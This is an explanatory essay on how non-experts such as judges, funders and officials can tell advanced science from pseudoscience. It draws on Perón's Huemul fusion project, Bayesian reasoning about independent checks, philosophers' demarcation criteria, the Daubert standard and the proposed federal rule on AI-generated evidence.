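# How non-experts can tell advanced science from convincing pseudoscience

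## The decision a non-expert overseer faces

Governments, courts, companies and scientific journals often have to act on technical claims that the people in charge cannot assess. Some of these claims are advanced science, while others are pseudoscience, which is doctrine that its promoters present as reliable science although it lacks the justification science requires. Someone who cannot follow the technical argument has to rely on indirect checks, such as the claimant's record or the result of a test, and some of these checks work much better than others.

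### Perón and the Huemul project

In August 1948 Juan Perón, the president of Argentina, met Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist who had just entered the country under a false name. Kurt Tank, a German aircraft designer already working for Perón, introduced them. Richter offered a device that would supply almost unlimited energy by fusing light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the sun. No country had achieved controlled fusion. Perón later told reporters that Richter had explained "all the secrets of nuclear physics" to him in half an hour.

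Perón could not tell whether Richter's method would heat hydrogen enough for its nuclei to fuse, or whether a jump in an instrument reading came from fusion or another cause. Argentina had physicists who could. But Perón's government had purged more than 1,000 professors from the universities, and he was on bad terms with those who remained. Mayo (2004), in *More on the Value of Ronald Richter’s Work*, recalls that Perón was strongly inclined to believe in any project run by a German scientist and gave Richter a blank cheque. The historian Zulema Marzorati (2003), in *Plantear utopías. La formación de la comunidad científica*, adds that Perón had no scientific adviser and trusted his political intuition instead. Richter had published no original work in any branch of physics.

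Building began in 1949 on Huemul Island, in a Patagonian lake. On 16 February 1951 Richter announced that an electric arc had heated hydrogen to fusion temperatures, which he inferred from photographs of the light's spectrum. A week later a technician suggested that the photographic plate had tilted while the crew was setting up the run. Richter refused to repeat the experiment and ordered the reactor dismantled. On 24 March Perón told the world's press that Argentina had mastered controlled fusion. *Proyecto Huemul*, a short history from the international fusion project ITER, reports that he said energy would one day come in half-litre bottles, like milk.

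The affair ended only after a change of officials. In February 1952 the colonel responsible for the project told Perón that either he or Richter had to go, and Perón let the colonel go. His replacement was Pedro Iraolagoitía, a naval aviator. He was not a nuclear expert, as Puglisi (2015) points out in *Contraalmirante Pedro Eusebio Iraolagoitía*, but he had learned some mathematics and physics at the naval academy. Iraolagoitía visited the island, decided that Richter was trying to fool him with loud explosions, and persuaded Perón to order an inspection. The committee that went there in September 1952 consisted of Iraolagoitía, a priest, two engineers and José Antonio Balseiro, a young physicist whom the government had called back from England.

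Balseiro's report first objected that fusion would need about 40 million kelvin, while the centre of Richter's arc could reach at most 100,000. Balseiro also noticed that Richter's radiation detectors jumped whenever the arc fired, even with no fuel in the chamber, while the committee's own detectors stayed low. The engineer Mario Báncora recognised the apparatus as a "singing arc", a device about fifty years old that early radio engineers had used as a transmitter and that produced enough electrical disturbance to set off a Geiger counter. Luzuriaga (2005), in *Even in Translation, Richter’s ‘Science’ Unimpressive*, relates that Báncora then built such an arc in his own laboratory and got the same signals. Richter wrote a reply, but two other physicists found it inadequate. On 22 November soldiers occupied the island, where many of the instruments had never been connected to anything.

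### Overseers and their two errors

Perón was an overseer, someone who must decide whether to act on a technical claim without being able to judge it as a specialist would. Richter was the claimant, the person making the claim. Ministers and research funders are often overseers, as are judges who hear expert witnesses, journal editors handling papers outside their own field, managers reviewing engineering proposals, and people who must sign off on an AI system's output.

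An overseer can err by believing a bad claim (a false acceptance) or by dismissing a good one (a false rejection). Huemul was an expensive false acceptance. One estimate from the time put its cost at 62.5 million pesos, then about $15 million. Mayo gives $300 million in mid-1950s money, but this is probably a modern-money estimate with the wrong date, since ITER puts the cost at close to 250 million euros in today's money. Mayo also counts the damage to Argentine physics, because Richter never admitted any students to the laboratory.

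The same news story led to another funding decision, which turned out better. Lyman Spitzer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, read about Richter and dismissed the claim because the apparatus could not deliver enough energy to heat the gas. On a skiing holiday, Spitzer thought about how a magnetic field might hold a gas that hot, and he then took the idea to the US Atomic Energy Commission. James Tuck, who was pursuing a rival design at Los Alamos, thought Spitzer's promises "incredibly ambitious". The commission gave Spitzer $50,000 anyway, and by the autumn of 1953 he had a machine ready for experiments. ITER treats this as the true beginning of the research that led to its own reactor. Had the commission rejected Spitzer along with Richter, it would have made a false rejection, which is hard to see because it causes no visible loss.

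How sure an overseer should be before acting depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, A the loss from a false acceptance and R the loss from a false rejection. Accepting carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting carries one of p × R. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

p / (1 − p) > A / R.

Suppose that a bad grant wastes $50,000 and that a missed discovery would have been worth $50 million. The ratio A / R is then 1 to 1,000, so the funder should back an idea if it has more than about a 0.1% chance of being right. If a drug regulator approves a useless drug, the drug harms some patients and draws others away from treatments that work, and it may reach many people before anyone notices. If the regulator judges this four times as bad as withholding a good drug, it should approve a drug only when the evidence puts the probability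 that the drug works above 80%.

By this reasoning, Perón's first mistake was smaller than it looks, because a modest sum for a first experiment in 1948 might have been a fair gamble. An open-ended budget and an announcement to the world's press both needed much better odds, but Perón went ahead with both without asking for more evidence.

### Pseudoscience, fraud, error and unorthodox work

Claims that most specialists reject can be wrong in different ways, and a few are right. *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's. This is an honest error, and the palaeontologist will probably accept the correction once colleagues make a strong enough case. Ordinary argument has little effect on a creationist who believes that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus*,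 because the creationist is protecting a doctrine and has many ways to evade objections.

The same entry uses three imaginary biochemists to distinguish bad science from pseudoscience. The first misreads an experimental artefact as evidence that a certain protein matters in muscle contraction. The second does sloppy work on many topics without promoting a particular theory. Both are merely doing bad science. The third is doing pseudoscience, running one sloppy experiment after another and interpreting them all as support for the same rejected idea. Philosophers still disagree about the exact definition, but the term usually refers to sustained efforts to promote a doctrine that lacks scientific standing.

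Fraud, or deliberate deception, often looks orthodox. Scientists who invent data to advance their careers tend to make the results agree with established theory, since surprising results invite scrutiny. An overseer who screens only for strangeness will miss this kind of fraud and may well reject Spitzer's proposal, which was unorthodox but sound. It went beyond anything anyone had built, but it was consistent with known physics and led to a machine that others could examine.

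Nobody has settled whether Richter was dishonest or deluded. Marzorati and Puglisi call the project a fraud. Luzuriaga thinks Richter was deluded, partly because he never followed up his early results. Roederer (2003), in *Ronald Richter, Genius or Nut?*, finds it hard to choose between a clever impostor and a "scientific nut". The physicist Winterberg (2004) defends Richter in *More on the Value of Ronald Richter’s Work*. He concedes that the fusion claim was wrong, but points out that a later and equally public British claim for a machine named Zeta was wrong too, and argues that the arc itself was a credible experiment in high-temperature physics. That defence rests on the recollections of a colleague who, Luzuriaga suspects, saw the apparatus only after it was dismantled, whereas Báncora saw it running.

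Richter's sincerity hardly mattered to the funding decision, since the arc did not fuse hydrogen whether or not he believed it did. His conduct when challenged mattered more, because a scientist who was honestly mistaken would have wanted to know about the tilted plate.

### Why sound and unsound claims look alike from outside

New science is strange almost by definition, and both it and nonsense come in vocabulary that the overseer does not know. Richter could explain truthfully how the sun releases energy, and a listener who followed the explanation would feel informed, but it gave no evidence about whether the machine on the island worked. Outward signs of legitimacy are no better a guide, because promoters of pseudoscience also organise conferences, found journals and set up associations. The historian Naomi Oreskes calls the result "facsimile science".

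Richter did not need the trappings, because secrecy worked just as well. The island was closed, and he published nothing. In most fields that would have been damning, but British physicists were also working on fusion in secret at the time, and the great powers guarded everything nuclear. Outside visitors did not help much. According to Time's *Field Report*, the Dutch physicist Cornelis Bakker spent four days at the Huemul laboratories in 1951 and then refused to discuss Richter's research, and any findings went to his own government.

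The demonstrations also produced real effects, as the arc gave off intense light and noise and the counters responded. Most specialists judging from a distance were scornful, but the American physicist Ernest Lawrence warned against laughing the claim off and wanted every effort made to find out whether it was true. Edward Teller, a leading figure in the making of the hydrogen bomb, remarked in 1956 that one line of Richter's ideas suggested a genius and the next a madman. If Teller could not judge Richter from a single line, Perón had little hope of catching the problem by listening to him.

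### Content, source and consequences

An overseer can examine a claim's content, its source, or what happens when someone tests it.

Checking content means asking whether the argument is sound, as Balseiro did with the temperatures. A layperson can attempt only a crude version of this, which is unreliable. In 1951, some American physicists objected that a gas at millions of degrees would vaporise the walls of any container, as Time's *Energy of the Pampas* reported. Anyone can follow that argument, but a person who took it as decisive would also have rejected Spitzer, whose idea was to use a magnetic field in place of walls.

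Source checks cover the claimant's training, record and motives, and what other specialists think. A handful of letters in 1948 would have given good reason to doubt Richter, since few American physicists had heard of him and a former professor in Prague dimly remembered him as a so-so student. But a thin record is weak evidence by itself, because newcomers are sometimes right, and Spitzer had no record in fusion either.

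Testing a claim's consequences is often the best way for a non-expert to challenge it. The committee ran the arc without fuel and brought its own detectors, and neither step takes much physics to understand. If the counter jumps with the fuel left out, the fuel isn't causing the jump. Iraolagoitía also asked Richter to repeat the experiments at a navy mechanics' school, away from the island, and Puglisi writes that on two occasions they showed only the singing arc. Perón could have demanded any of this in February 1951, a month before the press conference. But some claims have no quick test, and the claimant often controls the equipment.

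### How far a passed check should move the overseer

In May 1951 Hans Thirring, who directed the Institute for Theoretical Physics in Vienna, put the chances at 99 to 1 that the Argentine explosion had taken place only in the mind of a crank or a fraud. Odds of this kind are the easiest form in which to reason about fallible checks. The starting point is the base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be true. The strength of a check is its likelihood ratio: how much more often true claims pass it than false ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

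odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 claims of some kind is real, so the odds that a given claim is real start at 1 to 999. A check passes 90% of real claims and 5% of false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. After a pass, the odds are 18 to 999, a probability of about 1.8%. Equivalently, among a million such claims, the check passes 900 of the 1,000 real ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 false ones, so only 900 of the 50,850 claims that pass are real.

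Most people expect a far higher figure because the check sounds good, and it is. If half the claims being checked were true, a claim that passed would have about a 95% probability of being true. The figure here is lower because the base rate is lower. Overseers seldom know the base rate precisely, so they have to estimate it by deciding what kind of claim they are looking at. "Papers by established plasma physicists" and "offers of unlimited energy from strangers" have very different base rates, and Richter's claim was of the second kind.

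Further checks raise the probability quickly if they are independent, meaning that a false claim that passes one check is no more likely than any other false claim to pass the next. The likelihood ratios then multiply. Three passes give 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832, so the odds become 5,832 to 999 and the probability about 85%. But requiring three passes also rejects more real claims, since only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of them pass all three. A drug regulator may accept that loss, but a funder of small grants probably should not.

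Checks that share a weakness provide much less evidence than independent ones. Suppose whatever fools the first check tends to fool the later ones, so a false claim that has passed the first check passes each later one 50% of the time instead of 5%. If real claims still pass 90% of the time, each check after the first has a likelihood ratio of only 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8.

| Checks passed | Probability if the checks are independent | Probability if they share a weakness |
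|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Two | 24% | 3.1% |
| Three | 85% | 5.5% |

If the later checks simply duplicate the first, the probability stays at 1.8% however many of them the claim passes.

Richter repeated the February 1951 experiment for members of Argentina's atomic energy commission and afterwards cited them as witnesses to the world's first thermonuclear reaction. Their presence added almost no evidence, because they were watching the same arc through the same instruments. The evidence against Richter was better because it depended less on his equipment. Balseiro estimated the temperature without relying on any detector, the committee used detectors independent of Richter's, and Báncora's arc was in another laboratory. The two physicists who later reviewed the case worked from Balseiro's report and Richter's answer to it, so their agreement counted for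 less than a fresh inspection would have.

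## What philosophers' criteria for science can and cannot settle

An overseer who cannot assess a claim's content might try the easier question of whether the claim is science at all. For about a century philosophers have looked for a demarcation criterion, a rule for separating science from pseudoscience. Most of their proposals concern the form of a theory or the behaviour of its defenders, which an outsider seems able to check. Federal judges in the United States, few of whom trained as scientists, have had to apply one of these rules since 1993.

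### Popper and falsifiability

The philosopher Karl Popper traced his interest in the problem to Vienna in 1919. That year British astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found that gravity bent their light by about the amount Einstein had predicted. Popper was impressed that the photographs could easily have gone against Einstein. He was less impressed by the psychologist Alfred Adler. When Popper described a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, Adler explained the case at once, though he had never seen the child. Popper asked how he could be so sure, and Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper's reply, which Pigliucci quotes in *The Demarcation Problem*, was that Adler would presumably now add this case to the thousand.

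Popper concluded that supporting evidence is too easy to find, and that it counts only when it comes from a test the theory could have failed. Under his criterion of falsifiability, a statement is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" qualifies, because one black swan would contradict it. A falsifiable statement can be true. It can also be untestable in practice, because in his late work Popper treated falsifiability as a matter of pure logic.

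One difficulty with Popper's criterion is that scientists can seldom test a theory by itself, as the physicist Pierre Duhem had argued before Popper. To derive a prediction, they also need auxiliary assumptions, for instance about their instruments or about what else is nearby. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone does not show which. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers kept the theory, looked for an unknown planet and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers again proposed an unknown planet, which they named Vulcan. No such planet exists, and the error was in Newton's theory. Someone using only Popper's criterion could not have distinguished the two cases at the outset.

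The criterion also admits theories that have already failed. The creationist claim that the earth is a few thousand years old is falsifiable even though it is false. The philosopher Imre Lakatos complained that on Popper's account a theory could be scientific without "a shred of evidence in its favour". Popper's answer was that scientists must also accept a falsification when it comes. He thought Marxism had begun as a scientific theory and lost that standing when its supporters refused to give up failed predictions. But this answer tests a theory's defenders rather than the theory, and it takes time to find out how they will respond to a failure.

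Even Popper misjudged Darwinism. In 1976 he called it a "metaphysical research program" rather than a testable theory, partly because natural selection seemed to him to reduce to the tautology "survivors survive". Biologists pointed to the many predictions of natural selection that field and laboratory studies had confirmed, and he withdrew the objection in 1977. He had applied a sound criterion but misunderstood the biology, a mistake that a non-expert overseer is even more likely to make.

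### Puzzles, research programmes and norms

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that Popper had generalised from rare upheavals. He believed that scientists usually take the reigning theory for granted and use it to solve puzzles. An astronomer whose prediction fails can measure again or adjust the model. An astrologer whose horoscope fails can explain the failure in many ways, but none of them helps to improve the next horoscope, so Kuhn held that astrology had never been a science. Popper replied that astrologers do solve puzzles, so Kuhn's criterion would count astrology as a science. Outsiders would find it hard to settle this dispute because they would have to tell productive puzzle-solving from unproductive activity in a subject they do not know.

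Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme, a series of theories in which each replaces the last. A programme is progressive if its new theories make surprising predictions that observers then confirm. It is degenerating if its supporters keep changing the theory only to fit facts they already know. This criterion handles the Neptune episode well, since the extra planet was a surprising prediction and astronomers found it. It works badly for a programme that has stalled but may recover. Continental drift made little progress for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, until surveys of the sea floor revived it in the 1960s. A stalled field also counts as degenerating even if its members are working hard and honestly to fix it.

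In 1978 the philosopher Paul Thagard tried to repair this by adding a condition about how practitioners behave. He called a field pseudoscientific if it fails to progress and its practitioners also make little effort to solve its problems, show no concern for how it compares with rivals and pick the evidence that suits them. Oddly, this definition makes astrology a pseudoscience only once modern psychology gave it a rival, so a horoscope could become pseudoscientific without its content changing. Thagard later replaced the definition with a longer list of features.

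The physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge also thought that any single test would fail. He described a field by ten features, including its community, aims, methods, stock of knowledge and what it borrows from neighbouring fields. A pseudoscience tends to be isolated from neighbouring fields and learn nothing from them. But a young science may also have few such links and little stored knowledge, so it can score badly just because it is young. There are many similar lists, including the chemist Irving Langmuir's symptoms of "pathological science". One survey listed in the bibliography of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gathered 70 criteria from 21 lists. Two philosophers have suggested weighting the criteria and adding up the score, but nobody has a principled way to set the weights.

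The sociologist Robert Merton looked at the norms of the scientific community instead. He named four in 1942:

- universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it;
- communism, in the sense of common ownership: findings belong to everyone;
- disinterestedness: institutions hold personal and ideological motives in check;
- organised scepticism: no belief is exempt from scrutiny, including beliefs that other institutions hold dear.

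Merton meant these norms to describe how science works. In 2023 Liam Kofi Bright and Remco Heesen turned one of them, common ownership, into a criterion for science. By their criterion, a claim is scientific to the extent that other researchers can access, use and check it. They accept that this makes secretive commercial research pseudoscientific, even when its methods and results are flawless. The criterion would have ruled out Richter's work, but also Britain's secret fusion research. It is better for an overseer to treat secrecy as a reason to give a claim less weight than as proof that the claim is bad.

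### Astrology: testable, tested and refuted

Whether astrology counts as science depends on the criterion. It passes Popper's logical test when an astrologer makes a definite prediction, but it fails his rule about accepting falsification because astrologers carried on after their predictions failed. Kuhn excluded astrology from science in all periods of history, while Thagard excluded it only in recent ones.

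An experiment by the physicist Shawn Carlson, published in *Nature* in 1985, is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay an astrologer. Carlson gave astrologers a stranger's birth chart and three personality profiles from a standard questionnaire, only one of which belonged to that person. The astrologers expected to pick the right profile at least half the time. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. They got 40 of 116 right, or 34%.

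If each choice counts as an independent trial, the probability of any particular run of 40 hits and 76 misses is (1/2)^116 with a true success rate of one half, and (1/3)^40 × (2/3)^76 with pure guessing. The second probability is about 280 times the first, and this likelihood ratio should cut the odds that astrologers can do what they expected by the same factor. The experiment provides less evidence about a much weaker ability, such as a success rate of 36%, which would take a far larger experiment to rule out.

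Learning that astrology is testable should barely change the odds that it is true, because most claims, true or false, are testable. If 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones were testable, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Richter's claim was also testable, since a second photograph with the plate held steady could have refuted it.

A claim that is testable but untested calls for a different decision from one that has been tested and failed. Spitzer's magnetic device was testable but untested in 1951, so it made sense to pay for a first machine. Astrology has failed every properly controlled test, according to Pigliucci, so it makes sense to stop funding it. An overseer who asks only whether a claim is scientific may reach the same answer for both.

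### Laudan's case for dropping the question

The philosopher Larry Laudan used this point to attack demarcation criteria in general. In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), he argued that a criterion should roughly match the cases on which scientists already agree and identify some feature of the methods or evidence that makes scientific beliefs more trustworthy. Ideally it should also give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. A necessary condition alone could show that astrology is not a science but not that physics is one, and a sufficient condition alone has the opposite limitation. Laudan added that labelling beliefs as scientific or unscientific has social and political consequences.

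He then went through the candidates from Aristotle onwards and found that none met the standard. He thought none would, because the activities that people call science have too little in common. He called "pseudo-science" and "unscientific" "hollow phrases which do only emotive work for us". On this view, it is better to ask how good the evidence is for each claim.

The argument gains some force from a 1981 court case over an Arkansas law that required schools to give creationism equal treatment with evolution. The law's opponents won in federal court, partly by arguing that creationism is not falsifiable. Laudan also opposed creationism, but he objected that creationists make many testable claims about the age of the earth and a worldwide flood, and that calling these claims untestable obscures the fact that they have been tested and found wrong.

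Pigliucci accepts that no short list of necessary and sufficient conditions defines science, but he argues that the distinction between science and pseudoscience is still useful. Ludwig Wittgenstein had pointed out that nobody can define "game" that way either. Many games have a winner, for example, but solitaire need not. People still use the word without trouble because games share overlapping similarities, as members of a family do. Pigliucci treats science as a family resemblance concept too, and places fields on two scales, one for empirical support and one for the coherence of their theory. Particle physics scores high on both. Much social science has good data but incomplete theory, superstring physics has sophisticated theory but no new data, and astrology and intelligent design score very low on both scales. In reply to Laudan, he says that some creationist claims are testable, but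 that supporters explain away every failed test, for instance by suggesting without evidence that the laws of physics have changed.

The two scales help to organise what specialists know, but they are harder for an overseer to use. Pigliucci suggests that fuzzy logic, which allows for degrees of truth, could make the classification rigorous, though he concedes that someone would first have to devise measures of empirical support and theoretical soundness. An overseer who could already measure a field's theoretical soundness would not need the scales. The philosopher Samuel Schindler has questioned whether resemblance can distinguish science from pseudoscience, since any two fields resemble each other in some respects and one must already know which respects matter.

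Maarten Boudry partly agrees with Laudan. His 2022 paper, *Diagnosing Pseudoscience—by Getting Rid of the Demarcation Problem*, gives up the search for a boundary around science but keeps the term "pseudoscience". A theory can lack support in countless ways, he argues, but there are far fewer ways to make an unsupported theory look well supported, and they recur from field to field. This is probably the most practical of the philosophical proposals, because an outsider can learn to recognise these tricks without evaluating the theory itself. But it works only on doctrines whose promoters use them, so it will miss honest mistakes.

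### Hansson's definition and the agreement on cases

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, combines two conditions in his own definition. In the 2025 revision, a pseudoscientific claim is "at variance with the most reliable knowledge about its subject matter" available at the time, and it belongs to a doctrine "whose major proponents try to create the impression" that the doctrine is the most reliable knowledge on the subject.

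Hansson's examples show why he needs both conditions. A creationist book that describes the structure of DNA correctly fails the first, and a good chemistry textbook that gets the structure wrong fails the second. A creationist book that denies humans share ancestors with other primates meets both. The definition also allows a theory's status to change over time. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but someone who defended it today as more than a useful approximation would be promoting pseudoscience. The definition also covers science denial, in which people attack an established result and may have no theory of their own to which Popper's or Lakatos's criteria could be applied.

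Only someone who knows the subject can apply the first condition, a drawback Hansson accepts. He thinks the word "demarcation" has misled people because it suggests a border that surveyors have marked, where anyone can see which country a tree stands in. No one has put up such markers around science. An overseer who uses his definition to judge whether something is pseudoscience therefore has to find out what the best-informed people think, which requires choosing experts.

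Philosophers who disagree about the criteria for science still agree about most of the examples. Kuhn noticed that his criterion and Popper's sorted fields in much the same way, though for quite different reasons. Almost all scientists and philosophers agree that astrology, homeopathy, creationism, dowsing and Holocaust denial are pseudosciences. They seriously disagree about only a few fields, such as some schools of psychoanalysis.

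This agreement helps an overseer who faces a familiar doctrine, because the overseer can settle the matter by checking the list. It is weaker evidence that the criteria are reliable. Philosophers choose criteria partly because they give the accepted answer on well-known cases, so the criteria are not independent checks. Agreement among the criteria on astrology does not show that they would agree, or be right, about a new claim.

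### Falsifiability in court

American law has given one criterion a long trial in the hands of non-experts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects, and the Supreme Court had to decide which expert testimony a jury could hear. Many courts had followed a 1923 ruling that asked only whether specialists generally accepted a method. The Supreme Court now told federal trial judges to assess for themselves whether the expert's reasoning was sound. It suggested several factors:

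- whether a theory or technique can be tested, and whether anyone has tested it;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate, and whether there are standards for carrying it out;
- whether the relevant specialists generally accept it.

The court cited Popper to support the first of these. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, wrote that he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on falsifiability, and suspected some other judges would not either.

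Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, questioned 400 state trial judges about the Daubert factors for assessing scientific evidence and rated their answers. Only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4% of error rate, the two factors that would have let them examine a method directly. The judges did much better on peer review (71%) and general acceptance (82%), which concern what other specialists think.

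A judge who can't explain a concept in an interview might still notice a bad study. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) tested this by asking 144 Florida judges to consider expert testimony in a sexual harassment case. Some read about a sound study. Others read about a version with no control group, one in which a second factor could explain the result, or one in which the experimenter's expectations could have influenced it. Neither the flaws nor peer review reliably affected whether the judges would admit the testimony.

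Jurors are no more reliable a safeguard. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) gave similar materials to 248 people eligible for jury service. The participants rated the evidence lower when the control group was missing, but this did not change their verdicts, and they did not react to the other two flaws. A missing control is also the flaw that the Huemul committee exposed when it fired Richter's arc without fuel, and it may be the easiest one for a layperson to see.

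In *The Hidden Daubert Factor*, Meixner and Diamond (2014) found a more encouraging pattern in 208 federal district court decisions on whether to admit expert evidence. Judges seldom discussed a numerical error rate, but they often discussed how the expert's method could have gone wrong, and such discussion was a good predictor of whether they admitted the evidence. So judges may use the idea of an error rate without the term. But this does not establish that they used it correctly, because a written opinion gives the reasons a judge chose to record, and opposing lawyers had usually pointed out the weaknesses first, which no one did for the judges in the Florida experiment.

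The newest large survey, run in 2026 by the research agency of the federal courts, asked trial judges about the narrower subject of deepfakes, meaning realistic fabrications made with AI. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that of the 931 judges who replied (a 45% response rate), only 15 had seen a party challenge evidence as a deepfake. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that such a count leaves out any fakes that nobody questioned. The count also doesn't show whether judges now understand error rates better than they did in 2001.

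### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

The same committee has been trying to extend the *Daubert* approach to software-generated evidence. An expert who relies on an AI system must already satisfy Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. It is less clear what happens when a party offers the output without an expert. Furman gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who only pressed the button and doesn't know how the system works, so cross-examination can't test how the program reached its result.

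The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. An early version, which the legal news service Law360 quoted that May, would have required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the same standards as an expert's opinion, with an exception for basic scientific instruments. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought the rule premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said courts were already seeing the problem, especially in criminal cases.

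On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. It redrafted the text around "artificial intelligence" and added a requirement to warn the other side. The new draft would ordinarily require the party offering the evidence to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

The accompanying note says that a court should usually find that a system whose workings nobody can explain has not met the standard. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing that it seldom makes mistakes, for example through validation studies. The note also tells judges to consider whether those studies were done in conditions like those of the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer had access to the system. These questions are about results,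 and a judge is more likely to be able to answer them than to judge whether a neural network's method is sound.

No such rule is in force. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put it more than three years away at the earliest. The committee planned to hear from technical experts in the autumn, and according to Brinsa it opened its 15 October meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Meanwhile, judges must apply rules written for other kinds of evidence to AI output offered without an expert witness.

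### Judging a field's conduct over years

The criteria would have given Perón little help on the day of his press conference. Richter's claim was falsifiable, so it met Popper's criterion. Lakatos's criterion judges whether a series of theories is progressive or degenerating, and Thagard's examines the habits of a community of practitioners, but there was neither in this case. To apply Hansson's definition, Perón would have had to ask physicists. The most telling sign was Richter's refusal to repeat the run, and Perón could have learned of that only by asking people on the island.

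The criteria work better on a doctrine that is decades old, because its supporters have a record of conduct to examine. A health ministry deciding whether to keep paying for homeopathy does not need to understand the chemistry of extreme dilution. It can ask whether homeopaths have ever dropped a remedy because a trial went against it, whether they have predicted anything surprising that outsiders then confirmed, and whether they publish their failures. Officials can look for the answers in the field's journals and textbooks, although they may need help to judge whether an apparent concession is real.

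The same field can be judged science at one time and pseudoscience at another. According to Pigliucci, cold fusion, like Marxism in Popper's account, was a legitimate claim that failed its tests and became pseudoscience only among people who refused to give it up. A funder could avoid such cases by rejecting every field without a long record of good conduct, but that would also exclude every new field, including Spitzer's in 1951.

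## Judging a claim by reading it

A new claim has no track record, so an overseer often has only a document to judge it by. Scientists who receive many unsolicited theories have written lists of warning signs that let them set most of them aside in minutes. These lists appeal to outsiders because they can check several of the signs without specialist knowledge.

### Langmuir's symptoms

*Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968), the transcript of a 1953 talk, describes honest researchers who had fooled themselves. In 1929 Davis and Barnes, physicists at Columbia University, reported that alpha particles (helium nuclei) picked up passing electrons only at certain voltages, which had to be right to a hundredth of a volt. Barnes measured the effect by counting faint flashes on a screen in a dark room. Langmuir visited the laboratory and whispered to the assistant to change the voltage without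 telling Barnes. From then on, Barnes's counts had nothing to do with the voltage. Barnes at once blamed gas in the tube, but in 1931 he and Davis reported that they could not reproduce the effect.

Langmuir thought such cases shared six symptoms:

- the cause is barely detectable, and a stronger cause does not produce a stronger effect;
- the effect stays close to the limit of detection, or shows up only after very many measurements;
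- the researchers claim great accuracy;
- they offer fantastic theories that contradict experience;
- they answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot;
- the share of supporters rises to about half, then dwindles to nothing.

The first symptom matters because a real cause usually has a larger effect when there is more of it. The French physicist Blondlot believed that a brick left in the sun gave off "N-rays", which made a dim surface easier to see, yet ten bricks worked no better than one. This suggests the effect came from the observer's expectations. Faint effects are also suspect because researchers can always find grounds to discard a doubtful reading, and they tend to discard the ones that don't fit their expectations.

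A layperson can ask what happens when the dose doubles, and can often recognise an improvised excuse. The other symptoms are harder to use. Neutrino physicists also look for rare events near the limit of detection, and neutrinos are real. When Langmuir objected that the tube held too few electrons to explain the captures, Davis replied that electrons are waves and need not be in any particular place. Electrons do behave like waves, so only someone who knew the physics could tell that Davis was misusing this. Langmuir chose his cases because they had already failed, so they cannot show how often sound work has the same symptoms. And he exposed Barnes's error by secretly changing the voltage, which no reader of the paper could have done.

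### Lists for unsolicited theories

*The Crackpot Index* (1998), by the mathematical physicist John Baez, scores amateur theories of physics. A theory starts at −5 points and gains 1 point for every statement widely agreed to be false, 10 if the author opens by saying how long the work took, 40 if the author compares himself to Galileo, and 50 if the author claims the theory is revolutionary but gives no concrete testable predictions.

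Most of the items in the index concern the author's manner. They probably work because people who have a good result tend to write about the result, and people in regular contact with a field learn its habits. An outsider can count the references to Galileo but will struggle to count the false statements. However, a claimant who reads the index can remove those references.

In January 2008, readers asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about a preprint whose author claimed to have a fast method for telling whether two networks have the same structure. Aaronson had not read it, but it struck him as implausible. Three commenters thought it looked good, and then the author retracted it because of a bug. Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* lists the signs he relied on to decide within ten minutes whether a supposed solution to a famous problem was worth reading.

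Some of these signs also concern manner, such as a paper that is not written in TeX, the standard typesetting system in mathematics, or that contains pages of textbook material. The stronger signs concern content, and one of them is an argument that proves too much. Suppose a paper claims to show that a hard problem takes a computer an enormous amount of time, but its reasoning would apply equally well to an easier problem that computers are known to solve quickly. The reasoning must then contain an error, and the reader can reject the paper without finding it.

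Checking what a proof assumes exposes the flaw in many attempts to settle P versus NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Fortnow (2025), in *P v NP Papers Galore*, writes that one common type of failed proof assumes that a fast program would have to search through a huge number of possible solutions. A real proof also has to cover programs that work differently.

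Aaronson often rejects a claimed solution because its techniques seem too weak for the problem. He compares it to riding blindfolded around Boston for twenty minutes and then hearing that you have reached Beijing. You may see Chinese signs, but you are probably in Chinatown. To use this test, a reader needs to know roughly how far existing techniques are from solving the problem, and a non-expert usually doesn't.

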